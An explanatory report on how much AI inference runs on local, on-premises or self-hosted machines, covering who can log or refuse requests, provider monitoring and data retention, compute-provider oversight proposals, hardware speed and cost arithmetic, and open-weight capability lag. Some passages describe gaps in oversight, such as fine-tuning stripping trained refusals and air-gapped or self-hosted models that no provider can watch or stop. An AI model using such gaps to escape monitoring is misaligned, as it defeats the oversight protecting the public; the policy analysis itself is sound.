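# AI Models Run Outside the Major Providers' Servers: How Much Use Is Local, On-Premises or Self-Hosted, and What It Means for Oversight

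## Where AI models run and who can see the requests

A finished language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer trains the model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens. Anyone who has the weights and a machine with enough memory can run inference without the developer knowing.

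Most users never handle a model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to these "closed" models over the internet. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Google's Gemini models are closed, while its smaller Gemma models are open-weight.

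Where an AI model runs determines who can monitor its use. Many current controls on AI operate on the servers of a few companies. Each of these companies is a serving point, meaning that many users' requests pass through its machines and it can read, store or refuse those requests and block users. When someone runs a model on a home computer, no such company handles the requests. As more use moves to home computers, these controls cover a smaller share of it.

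### Who stands in the path of a request

The simplest case is the developer's own service. A lawyer who types a question into ChatGPT sends the text to machines OpenAI controls, and OpenAI can see the question, the answer and the account. Requests may also pass through a second company. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would offer its models through Google Cloud, and Anthropic already sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer remains involved when it sells through another company's cloud. Anthropic applies the same data rules on all three clouds to its *Covered Models*, the models it considers capable enough to pose a higher risk if misused.

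When a model's weights are open, companies other than its developer can run it. Together AI and Fireworks, for example, sell access to open-weight models that they run on clusters they manage. The host then receives the requests instead of the developer, and has the same technical ability to log or refuse them. Whether it does so depends on its own choices and the law it operates under.

"Open-weight" describes who may download a model, not where it runs. People often confuse open-weight use with self-hosting, which is a large error. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than self-hosting, because a hosting company can run the chips for them. That seems right, so growth in open-weight use doesn't necessarily mean equal growth in self-hosting. When a gateway (a service that passes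 developers' requests on to many models) reports a surge in open-weight tokens, those tokens have all gone through at least one company's servers.

Users who self-host run the model software themselves, many of them on machines rented from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what these companies can see, based on interviews and published privacy policies. They have the customer's name, billing address, card details and IP addresses. They know which hardware the customer ordered and for how many hours, and they measure power consumption and the traffic between machines. Some also record how hard each chip is working. By design, they typically cannot inspect the customer's code and data, which for a self-hosted model include every prompt and answer. A cloud company can shut off the whole account, but it cannot block a single model or request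 without inspecting the customer's code or data.

When a model runs on hardware that the user or their employer owns, there is no cloud host, and no outside company can log the requests. The hardware may be a laptop or phone (on-device inference) or a rack in a hospital's server room (on-premises inference). An employer that owns the rack can still log what its staff ask. *Local Inference*, a guide from Baseten, which sells hosted inference, lists among the advantages of local inference that the user's data never leave the device and that the model works without an internet connection.

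Two cases don't fit neatly into these categories. One is the small model that a phone maker builds into its operating system, such as Google's Gemini Nano or the models behind Apple's Foundation Models framework. The phone maker picks the model and writes the interface that apps use to reach it, so it has some control over what the model will do and can presumably change that with an update. But the model runs on the phone, so the phone maker does not need to receive the text.

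The other is a closed model that the developer delivers, sealed, to a customer's premises, as Google does with Gemini. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside connection. In the connected version, Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware. Google Cloud pairs the product with Nvidia chips that support confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. A vendor can use this technique to let customers run a model without letting them copy the weights. The system can log every inference call for the customer's own audits. *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version. This appeals to customers such as a foreign ministry worried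 about depending on an American supplier. It also means that a closed model can run where its developer can neither see its use nor stop it, so whether a model is closed or open-weight does not determine who hosts it.

### What a serving point can do

A company that serves a model can check who its users are. For certain uses, Anthropic requires a passport or other government photo ID and may also require a live selfie, while organizations must provide their legal name, address and registration number (*Identity verification on Claude*). Governments can also set conditions on access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, customers at first needed clearance from the US government to use it (Fortune, 2026).

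By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days on most requests made through its API, the interface that programs use. The logs may contain prompts, responses and results from classifiers, which are automated systems that flag suspect text. Some business customers get approval for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child abuse material.

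Anthropic adopted a stricter rule in June 2026, requiring at least 30 days' data storage for its most capable models. Its reason was that serious misuse can be invisible in any single exchange. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example of the same problem from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access and what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question has innocent uses. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, which is some evidence that it believed its safety argument.

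Both companies then looked for ways to monitor use without reading customers' content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow signal, such as the category and severity of an alert. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under keys that only the customer holds. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a similar design, in which flags go straight to the customer's security staff and no Anthropic employee has to review anything. A bank that keeps all its logs under its own keys still isn't self-hosting, because each request passes through the developer's systems and the developer can refuse it. During the transition to its new system, Anthropic lets some customers use its strongest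 models with zero retention, but keeps its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems running on all of that traffic.

Refusals come from a model's training and from controls that a platform runs outside the model. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the effects of that training are in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning, a round of further training on a finished model, removes these internal safeguards, while the outside controls can survive it. Those controls include the classifiers on a server and the power to close an account. Anthropic closes accounts for repeated violations of its rules, among other reasons.

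The most drastic power is to withdraw a model altogether. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing access for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

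Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. It understood the government to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it held that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find too. Still, one letter was enough to take away a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans along with the foreigners the order covered. Nobody can cut off access in this way to weights that people have already downloaded.

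### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues look one step further down the supply chain, at compute providers, their term for firms that own data centers and make the computing power available to others. They argue that governments should use these firms as intermediaries, much as aviation law uses airlines to check passengers and financial law uses banks to check customers. Frontier models need so much computing power that their developers can hardly avoid using a compute provider or being one themselves.

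The paper gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect weights and other secrets from theft. As record-keepers, they keep data about customers and their usage, most of which they already collect for billing, so that investigators can later trace a harmful system to a person or company. As verifiers, they confirm who the customer is and check the customer's claims about whether the hardware is being used for training or inference, and how much. As enforcers, they deny machines to customers who break the rules.

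Some of this would be routine, since these firms already keep records and cut off accounts. Their security is decent against opportunists, but Heim and colleagues judge it inadequate against well-resourced experts such as state hackers. Verification is less certain. The paper cites classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using only technical readings from the chips. It also gives good reasons for caution. Most of the test data came from workloads the researchers ran themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be far too high when a false alarm means a report to a regulator. A customer could also hide the work by disguising it or splitting it among several providers.

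For self-hosting, the proposal's scope matters more than its accuracy. Heim and colleagues target frontier developers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and intend to leave small customers alone. A company that rents one server to run an open-weight model falls far below that threshold. Their definition of a compute provider also excludes ready-made model services, though they add that the same roles could help if a government wished to regulate those services. Ansari lists the legal basis in their case study, US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, as revoked.

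Ansari argues that the idea carries over from training to inference, since many of the same companies do both, but that the practical work changes. Training involves a few large customers with long jobs, while inference involves a very large number of small requests, many of which come from programs. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of the twenty possible inference controls that Ansari rates, including account tracing, output filters and rate limits. Those ratings apply to large commercial providers. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage and does not rate controls for them.

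*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether a cloud company could spot dangerous use of its rented machines from computing patterns alone, such as a customer using an unusual amount of inference to hunt for software flaws. This might work if such use stays unusual enough to stand out, but nobody knows whether it will. The paper also reports the objection that identity checks by cloud companies clash with privacy rules.

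### Three meanings of "outside"

Claims that AI use is moving "outside" the big companies can cover quite different amounts of activity, depending on the definition. The narrowest definition includes only inference on machines that the user or the user's organization owns. A middle definition adds rented machines on which the user runs the model. The broadest includes everything beyond the major developers' own services, such as open-weight models on hosts like Together AI. A major developer's closed model that a customer reaches through Amazon's cloud is inside under all three definitions.

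| Arrangement | Outside company able to read a request | Outside company able to stop it | Counts as "outside" in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major developer's own service | The developer | The developer | No meaning |
| Another company hosting open weights | The host | The host | Broad |
| Self-hosting on rented machines | Normally none | The compute provider, by cutting off the account | Middle, broad |
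| Self-hosting on owned machines | None | None | Narrow, middle, broad |
| Phone maker's built-in model | Normally none | The phone maker, by changing its software | Narrow, middle, broad |
| Closed model sealed on a customer's premises | None if air-gapped | None if air-gapped | Narrow, middle, broad |

The placement of the last two rows is a judgment call. They are grouped with owned machines because the requests stay on the customer's equipment, but a company still chose the model and set its limits. The broad meaning is also imprecise, because it depends on which developers count as major. The narrow and middle meanings matter most for oversight, because a request that is outside only in the broad sense still passes through a company that could check it.

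### Shares of what?

The answer depends on the unit of counting as much as on the definition. Constellation Research reports that in June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on one gateway, run by the software company Vercel, but received less than 4% of the spending. Roughly one in eight enterprise customers there had at least one such model in production. Anthropic's models had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, so an average Anthropic token cost more than 13 times as much as an open-weight one. All of this traffic was hosted, so these figures don't measure self-hosting, but the choice of unit also matters there, and the gaps between measures are wider.

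In a hypothetical town, 100 people use AI. All of them use a hosted assistant, at 9,700 tokens a day each, and 30 also use the model built into their phones, at 1,000 tokens a day each. Local use then reaches 30% of the people and makes up 3% of the tokens. Its share of computing is even smaller. The computing per token grows roughly with the number of active parameters, which are the weights the model uses for that token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Baseten puts the practical limit for good phones at one or two billion parameters. If the phone model uses 2 billion parameters per token and the hosted model uses 40 billion, local use makes up about 0.15% of the computing. It makes up none of the spending on AI services, because nobody bills for tokens produced on a phone.

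All of those figures describe the same town on the same day. The available evidence also uses different units. Surveys count people or companies, traffic records count tokens, and chip sales give an upper limit on the amount of computing. A survey result of 30% and a traffic estimate of 3% may therefore be consistent.

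## Engineering calculations: what a machine can run, how fast and at what cost

Whether a model can run outside the major providers' servers depends first on how much memory the machine has and how quickly its processor can read that memory. Both figures are on the specification sheet, so simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of which models a laptop or server can run and how fast they will answer. Cost is harder to estimate because it depends on how many hours the machine is in use and how many users share it.

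### Memory and quantization

The weights have to fit in memory, because disks are too slow. Patel and Wisdom (2023), in *On Device AI*, calculated that a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits per weight, needs 14 GB/s of reading to produce just one token a second. The fastest PC drives of the time managed about 6 GB/s. The space the weights take up is:

**gigabytes of weights = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8**

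Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight it needs 54 GB of memory, more than any gaming card has. Quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser value, reduces this to 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Actual files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision. Dell's *Professional vs. Consumer GPUs* gives about 75 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, where the formula gives 70 GB.

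Rounding loses information, so quantized models can be less accurate. The other way to fit a large model is to add memory. Tom's Hardware's *Local AI clustering with Dell's Pro Max GB10* describes joining two 128 GB desktops to get 256 GB.

The machine also needs working memory for the context, which is everything the model has read and written so far in a session. The model keeps intermediate results for each token of context in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives enough detail to calculate its size. Of the model's 64 layers, 16 keep a growing cache, and each of those stores 2 × 4 × 256 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 64 KB per token. A context of 8,000 tokens takes about half a gigabyte, and the model's full native context of 262,144 tokens takes about 17 GB, more than the 4-bit weights themselves.

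Online sizing tools can overestimate the memory needed per token of context. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B* uses 256 KB per token, four times too much, apparently because it counts all 64 layers. The error is only about 1.5 GB at 8,000 tokens, but it would rule out long contexts on machines that can hold them.

### Speed for one user

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every weight that the model uses. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, therefore sets a ceiling:

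**tokens per second ≤ bandwidth in GB/s ÷ gigabytes of active weights read per token**

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory and reads it at 1,792 GB/s. Qwen3.8 27B takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so the card's ceiling for that model is 1,792 ÷ 13.5, or about 133 tokens a second. Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small desktops, comes with up to 128 GB but reads it at only 273 GB/s, so its ceiling for the same model is about 20 tokens a second. StorageReview, a site that benchmarks hardware, says the main choice for anyone buying a local AI desktop in 2026 is between a large pool of slower memory and faster cards that cost several times as much and use several times as much power.

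Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) compiles the site's measurements for this model at roughly 4 bits per weight. A Dell desktop with the GB10 generated 11.0 tokens a second for one user, 54% of its ceiling. A Corsair workstation generated 19.8, or 44% of the 45 tokens a second that its Intel card's memory bandwidth of 608 GB/s would allow. Both fell short of their ceilings partly because the file format uses more than 4 bits per weight. The machines also ran different operating systems and drivers, so the tests don't show which is better designed. The results suggest using half the ceiling as a first guess at real speed.

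Speculative decoding gets around the ceiling. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single reading of its weights, so each correct prediction saves a reading. The cloud company Lambda reports that this raises the output of one large model on its servers by 60–90%.

Patel and Wisdom set the minimum acceptable speed at 8.3 tokens a second, their estimate of average reading speed. That was reasonable in 2023, when models mostly answered straight away, but Qwen3.8 27B by default writes out its reasoning first. At 11 tokens a second, a user whose question takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning waits about seven and a half minutes for the answer to begin.

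### Mixture-of-experts models

Halving the bits per weight through quantization halves the memory a model needs and doubles its maximum speed. A mixture-of-experts design raises the maximum speed but doesn't reduce the memory needed. Such a model contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them, so the processor reads only those few. All of the experts must still be in memory, because the next token may go through different ones.

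Google's Gemma 4 26B has almost as many parameters as Qwen3.8 27B but uses only 4 billion of them per token, whereas the Qwen model is "dense", meaning that it uses all of them. At 4 bits, the Gemma model takes up 13 GB, and the machine reads 2 GB of that per token. Its ceiling on the GB10 is 137 tokens a second, against 20 for the Qwen model. GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips, gives a speed of 85 tokens a second for the Gemma model on consumer hardware but doesn't specify which hardware.

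Machines with plenty of slow memory gain the most from this design. At 4 bits per parameter, a dense model with 120 billion parameters would take up 60 GB and fit on a 128 GB desktop, but it could generate at most 4.6 tokens a second. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B takes up about the same space but uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so it could generate up to about 109 tokens a second.

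### From a phone to a server

The table applies both formulas to machines of very different sizes, with all models at 4 bits. The phone's specifications are illustrative round figures for a recent high-end device. The server has eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips, each with 192 GB of memory and about 8,000 GB/s of bandwidth.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Model | Weights | Read per token | Ceiling, one user |
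|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 12 GB | 75 GB/s | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 1.9 GB | 1.9 GB | 39 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | Qwen3.8 27B | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 133 tokens/s |
| GB10 desktop | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | Qwen3.8 27B | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 20 tokens/s |
| GB10 desktop | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | Gemma 4 26B | 13 GB | 2 GB | 137 tokens/s |
| Eight-chip server | 1,536 GB | 64,000 GB/s | Kimi K2.6 (1,000B, 32B active) | 500 GB | 16 GB | 4,000 tokens/s |
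| Eight-chip server | 1,536 GB | 64,000 GB/s | Qwen3.8-Max (2,400B, 95B active) | 1,200 GB | 47.5 GB | 1,350 tokens/s |

The phone's row is optimistic, because a model on a phone shares memory and bandwidth with every other app, and the phone has a small battery and no fan. Patel and Wisdom reserved half of the bandwidth for other uses and arrived at a limit of about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits for an iPhone 14. Phones have faster memory now, but Baseten puts the practical limit even lower, at one or two billion parameters. Heat and battery life presumably explain much of the difference, since the formulas leave both out.

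Windows laptops with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, which went on sale in October 2026, can have up to 128 GB of memory, as much as the GB10 desktop. In measurements that Voltgrid News compiled, a small desktop with the same chip generated 13.1 tokens a second running Qwen3.8 27B, slightly more than the GB10.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is too large for nearly all personal computers. The main exception is Apple's M3 Ultra desktop, which Baseten lists with up to 512 GB of memory and 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The 4-bit weights alone would take up 500 GB, so an owner would have to quantize the model further. At 3 bits, it takes up 375 GB and can generate at most about 68 tokens a second.

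An organization with an eight-chip server can run much larger models. According to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in August 2026. At 4 bits, the weights fit on eight B200 chips with some 300 GB to spare, but not on eight of the older H200 chips, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. The server's speed ceilings are unrealistic, though, because at such speeds other delays, such as the chips waiting for one another, matter more than bandwidth.

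### Why sharing a machine makes tokens cheap

When one person uses a model, the processor reads gigabytes of weights to produce each token. With many users, it can read the weights once and produce a token for each of them. This technique, called batching, is the main reason hosted inference is cheap.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) presents calculations for running Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips with a combined bandwidth of 576,000 GB/s. In its basic example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

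1. Reading 500 GB of weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 readings, or about 868 milliseconds, and processing the prompts adds one more. All users share this time, however many there are.
2. Each user also has a KV cache, about 280 MB on average, which the chips must read again for every token. This adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the 1,000 tokens.
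3. Memory traffic for a batch of B users therefore takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds.
4. The calculations take about 1.5B milliseconds, and the chips can do them while they read memory. The batch takes whichever time is longer. The two are equal at about 870 users.

Up to that point, another user costs almost nothing:

| Users in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user |
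|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 ms | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 874 ms | 11,400 | 1,144 |
| 100 | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 767 |

Serving 869 users at once instead of one slows each user's output by a third but multiplies the total output by 580. The rack costs about the same per hour either way, so each token costs 580 times as much with one user. Beyond 869 users, the calculations become the bottleneck, and adding more users slows everyone down without increasing the total output.

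These figures are uncalibrated. Epoch AI then fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. The fit implied that the chips reach 65% of their stated computing speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds at every step. These adjustments lower the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. A fuller version of the uncalibrated model, which included speculative decoding, had given 610,000 to 640,000. The calibrated figure still involves some extrapolation, because the largest test runs used far fewer than 72 chips.

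The one-user figure of 1,150 tokens a second is the least realistic. It assumes that the chips read all 500 GB for each token, but a single user's token needs only about 16 GB of experts, which would make the true speed higher. However, a delay of 5 milliseconds per step limits a lone user to 200 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Sharing therefore probably matters at least as much in practice as the simple formula implies.

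In tests, the cost per token also falls as more people use the machine at once. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tested Kimi models on this type of rack and calculated a cost of $0.705 per million tokens with about 27 simultaneous users, $0.334 with 167 and $0.058 with 1,203. This twelvefold drop would presumably be much larger if the comparison started with one user.

Small machines gain less from batching. In tests reported by Voltgrid News, eight simultaneous requests raised the GB10's output from 11.0 to 35.3 tokens a second, or 4.4 per user. The Corsair workstation's output rose from 19.8 to 35.4. A household or small office can share a machine like this, but the savings are far smaller than a host's.

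Even an organization that fills its own eight-chip server may pay more per token than a host with racks. A rack can spread a model's experts across many more linked chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that, at about 64 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.13 on B200 chips and $0.06 on the rack. In another comparison, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* gives $0.21 for the newer B300 and $0.05 for the rack. The rack's advantage depends on how fast users want their answers. At 103 tokens a second per user, which requires smaller batches, the B200 chips were slightly cheaper.

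### The memory shortage

Local inference needs a lot of memory, and memory became much more expensive in 2026. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a GB10 desktop with 128 GB, launched at $3,999. By October it cost $6,995, according to *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026). Nvidia's partners began selling versions with half the memory, such as Dell's at $4,999, which is $1,000 more than the 128 GB version cost at launch.

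In late November, the cheapest 128 GB machine in the makers' US stores cost $3,499.99 and used AMD's Strix Halo chip, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). Microsoft's RTX Spark desktop cost $5,999.99, and the only GB10 machine in stock cost $7,901.

Gaming card prices rose even more steeply. The RTX 5090 once sold for under $2,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports that the cheapest one at the retailer Newegg was $6,599 on November 15. Baseten's estimate of $5,000 for a complete computer with this card is therefore out of date. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen 35% in three months. It tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, so most buyers pay more than its figures.

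Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, links the increases to the cost of video memory. The data-center boom is driving up that cost. Gavois (2026), in *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go*, attributes the memory shortage very largely to Nvidia's demand for the high-bandwidth memory in its top chips. The growth of hosted AI is thus making local AI more expensive, at least until memory makers expand production.

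Hosts also pay more for memory, but they spread the added cost over far more tokens than someone who buys a 128 GB desktop for their own use and runs it for an hour a day.

### Cost per million tokens

The cost of each token depends largely on utilization, the share of hours in which a machine is producing tokens. A host charges only for the tokens a customer uses, while an owner also pays for the hours when the machine is idle.

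The owned card in this comparison is in Corsair's workstation, which costs $4,000 complete. The assumptions are a three-year life, no resale value, a power draw of 300 watts while working and electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Running around the clock at 19.8 tokens a second, it would write 1.87 billion tokens in three years, at a cost per million tokens of $2.14 for hardware and $0.63 for electricity. At 5% utilization, the electricity cost per token is unchanged, but the hardware cost per token is 20 times as high.

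SemiAnalysis' figures imply that each B200 chip in the on-premises server costs about $1.75 per hour to own and run. A large cloud operator might pay that much, so a hospital or law firm should expect to pay more. SemiAnalysis' costs are per million *total* tokens (input and output), as its *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* explains, while a hosted model's headline price is usually for output alone. If users send eight tokens for each one they receive, as in Epoch AI's example, $0.13 per million total tokens is equivalent to $1.17 per million output tokens.

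| Arrangement | Cost per million output tokens at 5% utilization | At 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Owned card, Qwen3.8 27B, one request at a time | $43 | $3.30 |
| Owned card, Qwen3.8 27B, eight requests at a time | $24 | $1.85 |
| Hosted Qwen3.8 27B | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| On-premises eight-chip server, Kimi K2.6 | $23 | $1.46 |
| Hosted Kimi K2.6 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

Even 5% of the time spent generating text is heavy use for one person. On the Corsair, that is about 86,000 tokens a day, or 64,000 words, and the host would charge less than $8 a month for the same output. To match the host's price, a single user would have to keep the machine generating text about 90% of the time, and eight people sharing it would have to keep it running about 45% of the time.

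The hosted prices in the table exclude the charge for input, which is $0.50 per million tokens for the Qwen model. With eight input tokens per output token, the host's full price is $7 per million output tokens. Including input makes owning a machine more competitive, although the machine also takes time to process prompts. Even if it processed them instantly, a single user would break even only if the machine were generating output a third of the time, about eight hours every day of the year.

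The on-premises server breaks even with the host's output price at about 29% utilization. A server busy for 40 office hours a week is at 24%. Counting the host's input charges would lower the threshold and higher local costs would raise it, so it is uncertain whether a typical organization would save money.

The 29% figure also depends on large batches during the busy hours. If only a few people use the server at once, it produces far fewer tokens per hour, and the cost rises again. At full load, the eight chips process about 2.6 billion tokens a day, input and output combined. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. About 110 employees using that much would fill the server if their requests were spread evenly through the day and night. A software company could come close to that level of use, but a small clinic could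 not.

Self-hosting is harder to justify on cost for organizations that rent machines. In May 2026, the cloud marketplace Spheron listed B200 chips at $11.12 per hour on demand and $5.25 at the discounted "spot" rate for capacity the provider can take back. Even at full load, running Kimi K2.6 costs $7.40 per million output tokens at the on-demand rate and $3.50 at the spot rate. The on-demand figure is almost twice what the host charges for output, not counting its charges for input.

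### Vendors' break-even claims

Companies that sell local hardware tend to compare its price with a large monthly cloud bill. Dell's marketing for its GB10 desktop puts cloud costs at $500 to $2,000 a month for teams that experiment continuously. At those rates, the $7,901 machine would seem to pay for itself in 4 to 16 months.

This holds only if the desktop can replace what the team was renting. At Spheron's on-demand price of $5.52 per hour, the amounts in Dell's range would pay for 3 to 12 hours a day on one H200 chip. An H200 reads its memory at about 4,800 GB/s, roughly 17 times as fast as the GB10. For inference, the desktop would need many more hours to do the same work, and at the upper end of the range it would need more than 24 hours to do each day's work.

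A team that buys tokens instead of renting chips has even less to save. Running Qwen3.8 27B with eight simultaneous requests day and night, the GB10 generates about 93 million tokens a month. A host would charge about $280 for that output, or $650 with eight input tokens included for each output token. At a quarter of that use, the machine would take about four years to pay for itself, even with input included. Dell's argument is stronger for teams that train and test models all day, or that can't send their data elsewhere.

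The comparison is different for individuals, because most pay a flat subscription. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) suggests that a large hardware purchase may make sense as subscriptions, now $20 to $200 a month, get more expensive or allow less use. An RTX Spark laptop costs up to $6,000. At that price, it would take 25 years to pay for itself by replacing a $20 subscription, or two and a half years by replacing a $200 one. Someone who needed a $2,000 laptop anyway would recover the extra $4,000 in 20 months by dropping the $200 subscription. These calculations leave out the value of the stronger models that a subscription provides.

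Break-even calculations are less relevant to machines that people already own. A gamer with a suitable card pays only for the electricity to run a model, which is well under a dollar per million tokens in the Corsair example. Cost is also not the deciding factor for buyers who want privacy, which Ackerman considers the real selling point for many. High prices probably slow the purchase of new machines for local AI more than they limit the use of existing ones.

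### Agents and long contexts

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes. The text it reads and writes accumulates in its context. Epoch AI treats about 25,000 input tokens as typical for a coding agent's request, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

Long contexts take up memory and slow generation. For Qwen3.8 27B, 100,000 tokens of context add about 6.6 GB of cache, which the processor must read along with the weights for every new token. This lowers the GB10's speed ceiling from 20 tokens a second to about 14, and the full 262,144 tokens lower it to 9. Each agent also needs its own cache. A 32 GB card has room for only two agents with 100,000 tokens each, while a 128 GB desktop can hold more than a dozen, so large, slow memory becomes more useful as contexts grow.

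The model also has to process the context before it can generate any output. Processing 100,000 tokens takes minutes on a GB10 desktop. HotHardware's *Dell Pro Max GB10 Review* found that adding a second machine halved the wait. An agent that keeps its cache between steps needs to process only the new text each time. Keeping the cache is easier on a machine with one user than on a host's server that must make room for others.

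Hosts also lose efficiency when inputs are long. Users in a batch share the model's weights, but each needs a separate cache, so batching helps less when the caches are large. In Epoch AI's uncalibrated model, the batch size at which a rack stops gaining efficiency falls from 869 users to 130 when the input grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips produce about one-fortieth as many output tokens as with 8,000. Epoch AI expects demand for long-input work to outgrow the supply of chips, which would push up the price of tokens from large models.

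Speed also matters less for agents. Someone waiting for a chat reply will hardly tolerate 11 tokens a second, but an agent can work at that speed overnight. In ten hours, the GB10 would generate about 400,000 tokens at its measured short-context speed, and fewer as the context grew. Ten hours a day is 42% utilization, far more than a person typing questions could achieve. Agents therefore make ownership more economical for people with enough work to leave running, if a model small enough for their machine can do that work unattended.

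## Capability tests: how far local models trail the best hosted ones

Whether a local machine can take over work from a hosted model also depends on how capable the local model is. Researchers usually express the gap between models as a capability lag, the time between the best closed model reaching a score and another class of model reaching it. If a closed model scores 75% on a test in December and no open-weight model does so until July, the lag is seven months.

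How far local models trail the best hosted ones depends on the machine they run on. The strongest open-weight models need a server with several data-center chips, which companies and hosts can afford but few individuals can. A gaming card or good laptop can hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters, and a phone can hold models of a few billion. The common claim that open models are "four months behind" refers to the server-sized models.

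### Models that need a server

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it used the index to compare the best open-weight models of any size with the best closed models since January 2023. For each level on the index, it measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones. It counted a model as having caught up once the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 only after about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

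Epoch AI measured the lag again in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamplings of the benchmark scores, and counted the closed model as clearly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the recalculations. On this generous test, the average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

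If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, released August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

The increase from three and a half months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because it is well within the earlier study's margin of error and the two studies used different methods.

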